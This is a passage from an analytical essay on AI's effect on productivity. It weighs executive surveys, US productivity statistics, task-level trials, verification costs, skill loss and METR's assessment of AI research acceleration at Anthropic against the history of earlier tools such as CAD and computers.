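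Hours of use are more informative, and they are low. About 28% of the executives did not use AI in a typical week, and another 41% used it for an hour or less. Only 7% used it for more than five hours. The employees averaged 1.8 hours, which is less than 5% of a 40-hour week.

But use is growing quickly. British executives used AI for an average of 0.9 hours a week in early 2025. Less than a year later, they used it for 1.4 hours. When the researchers repeated the survey in summer 2026, with nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries, the average was 2.1 hours and 78% of firms used AI. More than half of AI spending came from 2% of firms, so the software company with unlimited AI was far from typical.

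### What firms and workers have noticed

In the winter survey, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity (sales per employee) over the previous three years, and more than 90% said the same about employment. The average effect on productivity was a gain of 0.29% over the whole three years, or 2.6% among firms that reported any effect.

Estimating what would have happened without AI is harder for executives than predicting their firms' sales and employment, which they had done accurately in earlier surveys. If sales per employee rise by 4% in a year, a manager has no easy way to tell whether the figure would otherwise have been 3.5%, and may reasonably answer that AI had no effect. The researchers also had to turn broad answers into numbers, and they counted any gain above 5% as 7.5%, so a firm that had gained 30% would have raised the average too little.

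Managers can also overestimate their gains. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and described AI adoption as "widespread but shallow". The executives reported that AI had raised productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. Most of the gains came from new products and higher demand, with less from cost cutting.

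By summer 2026, executives estimated that AI had added about 0.2 percentage points a year to their firms' productivity growth over the past three years. They expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three. The estimate for the past three years is still small, but it is about twice the winter estimate, which was 0.29% in total over three years. The later survey covered more countries, which may explain part of the increase.

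Workers' pay and hours had not changed noticeably either, at least in the early years. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish records and found that AI chatbots had close to zero effect on earnings and employment as of 2024, according to Yotzov and colleagues.

Chatbots may still have saved time. A worker who finishes a report an hour early may spend that hour on another report or a break, and the official record of their hours and salary will be the same. The Danish result is evidence against claims that chatbots had already replaced many workers by 2024, but it provides little evidence about the agents that came later.

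### How large gains on tasks become small national gains

A worker who says AI makes some tasks much faster and an executive who says it has hardly changed the firm's output can both be right. The calculation below uses invented numbers, except that the first column matches the American employees' average of 1.8 hours a week. Both cases assume a 40-hour week and no AI use three years earlier.

| | Light use | Heavy use |
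|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI | 60% | 60% |
| Hours each user spends with AI per week | 3 | 9 |
| Productivity ratio during those hours | 1.33:1 | 2:1 |
| Extra work each user could do, in hours | 1 | 9 |
| Extra work, averaged over all workers | 0.6 hours | 5.4 hours |
| Gain if all the time saved goes into output | 1.5% | 13.5% |
| Gain if half of it does | 0.75% | 6.75% |
| Gain per year over three years | 0.25 points | 2.25 points |

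In the light-use column, a user does four hours' work in three. The speed-up is noticeable, but it applies to only 3 of her 40 working hours, and four in ten of her colleagues do not use AI. Half of the time saved goes into things that do not raise output, such as extra drafts. The remaining gain of 0.25 points a year is close to what executives reported in summer 2026. The match is not strong evidence, because other plausible assumptions would give a figure half or twice as large.

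In the second column, each user spends three times as many hours with AI and gains three times as much per hour, so the final gain is nine times as large. Small effects so far could therefore become large within a few years if both use and quality keep rising. But most people may already use AI for the tasks where it helps them most. If so, tripling the hours would less than triple the gain.

Programming gives an upper limit on what the best-documented gains could add to the economy by themselves. Daniotti and colleagues estimate that the United States spends $400 billion to $600 billion a year on wages for coding, or about 2% of GDP. If every programmer became 1.5 times as productive, like those at the software company, the country could produce the same code with a third less labour, a one-time saving of about 0.5% to 0.7% of GDP. Spread over three years, that would add roughly 0.2 points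 a year to growth, not counting any benefit from the additional software that cheaper code would make possible.

### National productivity since ChatGPT

American productivity has grown faster lately. According to Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, the acceleration began at the start of 2023, and growth averaged 2.7% a year from then until autumn 2025. That is almost twice the rate from 2005 to 2018.

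Productivity growth picked up too soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for ChatGPT to be the cause. In February 2024, a year after the acceleration began, only 5% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the pick-up probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and code. They judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far and note that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

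The executives' estimates lead to a similar conclusion. Annual growth was about 1.3 percentage points above its 2005–2018 average. If AI added 0.2 points, as executives in the seven countries thought, it explains around 15% of the increase. The timing argument is weaker for 2025 and 2026 than for 2023, because far more people were using AI in the later years.

Companies have spent heavily on data centres for AI. This investment raises the amount of capital per worker, which can increase output per hour even if most firms get little from AI. That would fit with labour productivity growing rapidly while TFP stayed nearly flat in the year to early 2026.

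Brynjolfsson is among the economists who expect much more. Marketplace (2025) reports that he has bet Robert Gordon, the economist who doubted the computer boom of the 1990s, $400 on how much productivity will grow this decade. Brynjolfsson is ahead on recent figures, but he could win even if AI contributed little to that growth.

His work on the productivity J-curve offers a stronger argument. Firms that are learning to use AI and redesigning their work may be more productive than the statistics show, and to some extent this must be happening. But in an article for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, the economists who surveyed American firms with Baslandze report that most adopters rent their AI from outside providers and have added little capital of their own. Firms may have retrained staff without recording it, so the survey does not rule out a J-curve.

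Some industry data also support the optimists. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, looked for AI's effects in official industry accounts. Its main model suggests that AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs that industries need. The result became less robust when the researchers changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread, which is a serious weakness because nobody knows the right date. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship in the economy as a whole, but gains of about 30% in two uses.

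National figures are too imprecise to show whether AI has raised productivity. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that Americans had worked fewer hours in 2024 and 2025 than it had thought. Output was unchanged, so it raised its estimate of productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The revision came from counting hours more accurately, though optimists could read it as a sign that firms were managing with less labour. It was as large as the whole effect that executives attributed to AI.

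In the latest release, from November 5, 2026, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but at only 0.3% in manufacturing. An annual rate assumes that one quarter's growth continues for a year, so the actual increase during the quarter was about 0.9%. Productivity was 2.1% higher than in the same quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so growth in the previous three quarters must have averaged only about 1.6% at an annual rate.

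The year's 2.1% growth was slightly below the average since the end of 2019, even though AI models improved greatly and firms used them more. If AI were already adding a percentage point a year, as some forecasts predict for the coming decade, the rest of the economy would have had to slow down considerably. That is possible, but the release contains no evidence of it. Carollo and colleagues still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

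## Whether AI will follow the older pattern

We would expect AI to have a small effect on national productivity both early in a slow spread like that of computers and just before a much faster one, so we cannot use the national figures to distinguish between them. People who expect a slow spread argue mainly from how organisations change and how often AI makes mistakes, while those who expect a fast one point to things AI can do that earlier tools could not.

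### How fast organisations can change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's effects to unfold "over decades". He describes four stages, each with its own limit on how fast it can go. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations, laws and habits then adapt. Faster research does little to speed up the last stage. For example, AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions. A law firm still needs a product reliable enough for that work, and has to decide who is responsible when it fails. Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as his model for this kind of adjustment.

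He also uses radiology as an example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would do better within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades. This is good evidence against forecasts of mass unemployment, but weaker evidence about productivity. In the Swedish mammography trial, software cut the number of readings by 44%, and a hospital could use that saving to screen more women with the same staff.

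Narayanan estimates that AI assists with 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours and raises overall labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that AI makes those hours about 25% more productive. By December 2025, American employees were using AI for about 4.5% of a 40-hour week, which is still low but already above his upper estimate of 3.5%.

Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues at Microsoft agree in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) that most organisations have only sped up tasks within procedures designed before AI, so a document drafted faster still waits for the same approval. They expect much larger gains when firms rebuild those procedures, and name four obstacles: unclear responsibility for an AI agent's mistakes, data that machines cannot use reliably, systems that assume a person is filling in each form, and managers' short-term revenue targets.

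Rothschild and colleagues think that a new firm, with less to rebuild, will eventually show what a redesigned business can do and force the others to follow. The American factory survey gives this some support, since younger plants gained more from AI than older ones. But Rothschild and colleagues treat this rebuilding as certain and leave open only who will lead it. They give no date, so nothing that happens in the next few years could prove the prediction wrong.

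### The cost of checking

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that AI has a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. A spreadsheet can pass on a wrong number someone typed in, and a search engine can return irrelevant pages, but they don't make up arithmetic or sources. AI can produce a convincing answer that is wrong, so someone accountable for the result has to check it. Checking takes time and the same expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this a "verification tax". The net saving is the time AI saves on the draft minus the time people spend checking it.

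In April 2026 it emerged that the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had filed an emergency motion containing citations that AI had invented, and that the opposing lawyers had found them before the firm did.

The time needed for checking can limit the gain however fast AI becomes. If a lawyer needs ten hours to write a motion and three to check one, an instant draft makes her only 3.3 times as productive. If the drafts become so reliable that she can safely check one in five, she spends an average of 36 minutes on each and becomes almost 17 times as productive. A slightly more reliable tool may save her no time, because she gains only when she can stop checking every draft.

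Checking is an older problem than Frey suggests. The Prudential's clerks did each calculation on two arithmometers in 1877, which halved the benefit of the machines, and Airbus trusted a digital model whose wires turned out to be too short. The time checking takes also varies widely between kinds of work. A programmer can often test code automatically in seconds, while a lawyer has to read the cases a motion cites.

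Frey's own evidence shows this variation. In his examples, AI helped customer service staff, whose answers were easy to judge, but slowed down experienced programmers in METR's first trial. That trial used models from early 2025, and METR's second trial suggested, though not conclusively, that AI had begun to save programmers time. Programming, the harder of his two cases, has since become the field where AI helps most.

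The software company that doubled its programmers' output gave much of the checking to AI and let more changes through without human review. A law firm could do the same only if courts and insurers allowed it. Frey expects these institutions to change slowly, and that part of his argument does not depend on which model people use.

### Losing skill

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which better AI can reduce what a person produces, even after everyone has adjusted to it. Such a loss would differ from the delays in productivity gains that followed electric motors and computers, which ended once firms had reorganised.

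In the model, the result of a task depends on the worker's effort plus a contribution from her skill and the AI. More of either improves the result, but by less and less. The worker decides how hard to try by weighing a better result against the effort it takes. If the AI always works, she can try less and still do at least as well. If it sometimes fails, she has to decide how hard to try without knowing whether it will.

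In this invented example, the AI works half the time and contributes nothing otherwise. A report scores 20*x* − *x*² points, where *x* is the hours of work that go into it, up to ten. The worker stops when she expects further work to add fewer than four points an hour.

| AI's contribution when it works | Hours she works | Score if AI works | Score if AI fails | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
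| None | 8 | – | – | 96 |
| Worth 2 hours | 7 | 99 | 91 | 95 |
| Worth 4 hours | 6 | 100 | 84 | 92 |

The better AI lowers the average score because she relies on it more, and she loses more points when it fails than she gains when it works. This happens only if the benefit of extra work falls off more and more steeply. With other assumptions, the better AI raises the average.

But she also works fewer hours. Her score per hour rises from 12 to 15.3, so her labour productivity, as usually defined, has risen. Aouad and colleagues use "productivity" to mean the result of the task, not output per hour. The distinction matters less if effort means concentration rather than time, because someone who concentrates less over the same eight hours will produce less per hour.

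Their second mechanism, loss of skill, is slower. People maintain their skills through practice, so a worker who lets AI do the difficult parts may become less able to do them or to notice mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI were not significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding. Developers who asked the AI to explain concepts, or adapted its suggestions themselves, kept more of the benefit of practice.

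That trial studied people learning something new, so it provides little evidence about whether experts forget what they know. Research on calculators in schools is mildly reassuring, because students who also had ordinary lessons generally did not get worse at written arithmetic. But firms, unlike schools, may have no reason to provide such lessons. Frey warns that if firms hire and train fewer junior lawyers and analysts, they will eventually run short of people who can check AI's work. That shortage would appear years after the savings, so short trials would miss it.

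### What AI can do that CAD could not

CAD sped up drawing, but designers still had to write reports, attend meetings and check one another's work. AI can help with many of these tasks too. Technical work and communication together took up about 85% of the day for the engineers that Murotake and Allen surveyed. A tool that doubled their speed on all of it would multiply their output by 1.74, compared with 1.22 for a tool that made 20% of their work ten times as fast. This breadth is the best reason to think that AI will do more for office work than earlier tools did, although meetings are harder to speed up than the writing of minutes.

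AI agents can also work through a long job without a person stepping in between steps, and they have improved faster than some experts expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says she guessed in January 2026 that METR's estimate of the longest software task a model could manage would rise from about 5 hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR's estimate for a new model was about 12 hours, though the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

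Starting to use AI costs less than adopting CAD did, but heavy use can cost more. A CAD terminal cost about $70,000 in 1980, while most office workers already have everything they need to use a chatbot. According to *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, an investor's blog post about figures from OpenAI, the company's median researcher used $14 worth of AI a day in late March 2026 and more than $600 worth by mid-August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000. Spread over three years, the price of a CAD terminal was less than that per year, even after adjusting for inflation. Few firms would pay $150,000 a year for an ordinary employee's AI use without good evidence of what they were getting, though the price of a given task may fall quickly.

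### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies use AI to develop their next models, whereas drawing software did not design better drawing software. Between August and October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees.

METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with the company's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic had understated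 its earlier progress or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If so, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level on the main estimate, or 1.3 times on the lower one. AI still could not do the most important parts of model training on its own.

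Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, key intermediate measures and forecasts. METR also reported finding no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Its analysis of bottlenecks would be the most useful part for comparing AI with earlier tools, but Anthropic redacted it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

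METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it was willing to criticise the company. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR's assessment is good evidence that development has sped up, but weaker evidence of how much.

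The assessment also fits the older pattern, in which a large speedup in one part of the work produces a smaller one overall. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates how much faster the researchers must be working for progress to double. Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. AI has sped up only the first, so better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and computers are fixed, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. Later discoveries are also harder to make, so Cotra settles on roughly ten times.

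On these figures, a tenfold gain in researchers' work only doubles progress, because experiments can still run only as fast as the computers allow. The tenfold figure is an inference and depends heavily on the assumed weights. If labour counted for 70% instead of half, tripling the rate of discovery would take less than five times the labour. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, but programmers have misjudged their speed-ups before.

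### Whether faster AI research speeds up other work

An AI laboratory is close to the ideal customer for its own product. Its staff are expert users with access to the newest models, much of their work is code, and they can grade many results automatically. METR warned that the acceleration might apply only to such "well-specified" tasks and not to "messy" ones. A doubling of the pace at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of how AI would affect output at a hospital or a building firm today.

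Other firms benefit instead by getting better models sooner. Chip making in the 1990s is the closest precedent. Customers got much cheaper computers, but their own productivity did not grow nearly as fast as the chip makers'.

Faster AI research helps a firm less if the firm also needs years to reorganize. Suppose a firm needs a model that is two years away at the old pace, and will then take five years to retrain its staff and redesign its procedures. Doubling the pace of research brings the full gain forward from seven years to six. A firm that could use the model on the day of its release would get the gain in one year instead of two. Faster research would shorten the first firm's wait much more if AI could also do some of the redesigning, and forecasts of a rapid break from the older pattern mostly rely on this assumption. Coding agents have begun to do this work in software, but there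 is little evidence of it yet in other industries.

### How much the old cases can prove

The historical record can also mislead, because people tend to study the technologies that disappointed, since disappointment needs explaining. Suppose 80 of 100 new tools met their forecasts and 20 did not, and historians wrote about half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes. Readers would find ten failures and four successes, and might conclude that about 70% of tools disappoint, when only 20% did. For example, economists coined the term "productivity paradox" when computers did not raise measured productivity as expected, but they coined no term for the success of the HP-35 calculator, which outsold its most optimistic forecast several times over.

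Productivity gains can also look disappointing because they are compared with sales claims. American architects and engineers reported a ratio of 3.6:1 for CAD, far below one developer's claim of 24:1 but higher than they had expected. Experts' recent forecasts for AI have also been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

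The same tool can also disappoint in one place and succeed in another, so its average effect is a poor guide to any particular use. CAD did little for some drawing offices but was indispensable in chip design. Software for reading mammograms failed in American clinics but did the work of a second reader in an English trial.

There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be. Pocket calculators, CAD, office computers and electronic health records all depended on the same fall in chip prices, and most of the evidence comes from a few decades in the United States. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if *n* cases have all turned out the same way and we have no other information, the chance that the next will do so is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten independent technologies that were slow to raise productivity would therefore give a 92% chance that AI will be slow too.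 If there are really only two, electricity and computing, the chance falls to 75%, before we consider any differences between them and AI.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that disputes about whether advanced AI will transform society are largely disagreements about history. They say that "transformationalists", who expect profound change, and "skeptics", who do not, make different assumptions about whether machines can be intelligent, how far ahead to look, and what shape technological progress takes. The historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and extended the trend to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that progress in each technology levels off, but believes another technology that improves faster always follows.

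The last two assumptions affect how people read the productivity record. American productivity growth doubled after 1995 and fell back after 2004. Someone thinking about the next ten years may take this as a warning that gains arrive late and fade, while someone thinking about the next fifty sees one of a series of surges. Fisher and Severini rightly say that people who call a transformation inevitable have a great deal to prove, but the same is true of anyone who says that AI must repeat the history of computers.

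They go too far, though, in treating the dispute as mainly philosophical. Researchers can measure some of what is disputed within a year or two, such as whether programmers finish sooner with AI. The answer appears to have changed between early 2025 and 2026. The wider social effects are harder to predict from the nature of the technology alone. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* observes that AI companions took most people by surprise, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections has not happened.

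### Discounting particular steps

The gap between a tool's gains in tests and in practice can have more than one cause, so forecasters can't reliably apply a single ratio from history, such as a seventh, to every tool. In the Los Angeles trial of AI scribes, the better product cut time per note by about a tenth, a seventh of the saving in simulated visits. It fell short because doctors used it in only about 30% of visits, and even in those visits it cut time per note by only about 32%.

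If a hospital built the same scribe into every appointment, the general rule would still put the saving at about 10%. A forecaster who had separated the two causes would remove the discount for low use, keep the one for slower everyday performance, and predict 32%. If notes take up 23% of the doctors' working time, as they did in the five health systems, the two forecasts are savings of 2% and 7% of their hours. The 32% forecast could still be wrong, for instance if doctors had avoided the scribe in visits where it would not have helped.

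This approach also prevents a forecaster from applying the same discount twice. Different kinds of evidence already include different steps.

| Starting evidence | Already included | Still to discount |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration or laboratory test | Speed under good conditions | Everyday speed, adoption, task share, use of the time saved, organisation |
| Trial among people who chose to use the tool | Everyday speed | Adoption by everyone else, task share, use of the time saved, organisation |
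| Trial that gave the tool to a random half of the staff and timed one task | Everyday speed, adoption | Task share, use of the time saved, organisation |
| Sales or output of whole firms | Everything inside the firm | Weight in the economy, errors in the statistics |

The forecaster can then ask whether AI differs from the older tool at each remaining step. Surveys of how many hours a week people use AI are already a better guide to its adoption than the history of the arithmometer. AI should apply to a larger share of people's work than CAD did, and a time diary could be used to measure the difference. There is less reason to be optimistic about how people use the time they save, because they wrote extra drafts and reports when earlier tools made writing easier, and AI makes it easier still. The forecaster can even add a further gain if the firm has actually changed how people work together,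 as Boeing did. To allow for checking, the forecaster needs to know how many results people still examine, how long that takes and how many mistakes they miss.

The total remains uncertain even when each step is estimated separately. If five steps each preserve between 50% and 90% of the gain, the final gain could be between 3% and 59% of the one predicted. But a forecaster who lists the steps can see which one matters most, measure it next, and revise that estimate when a better model comes out.
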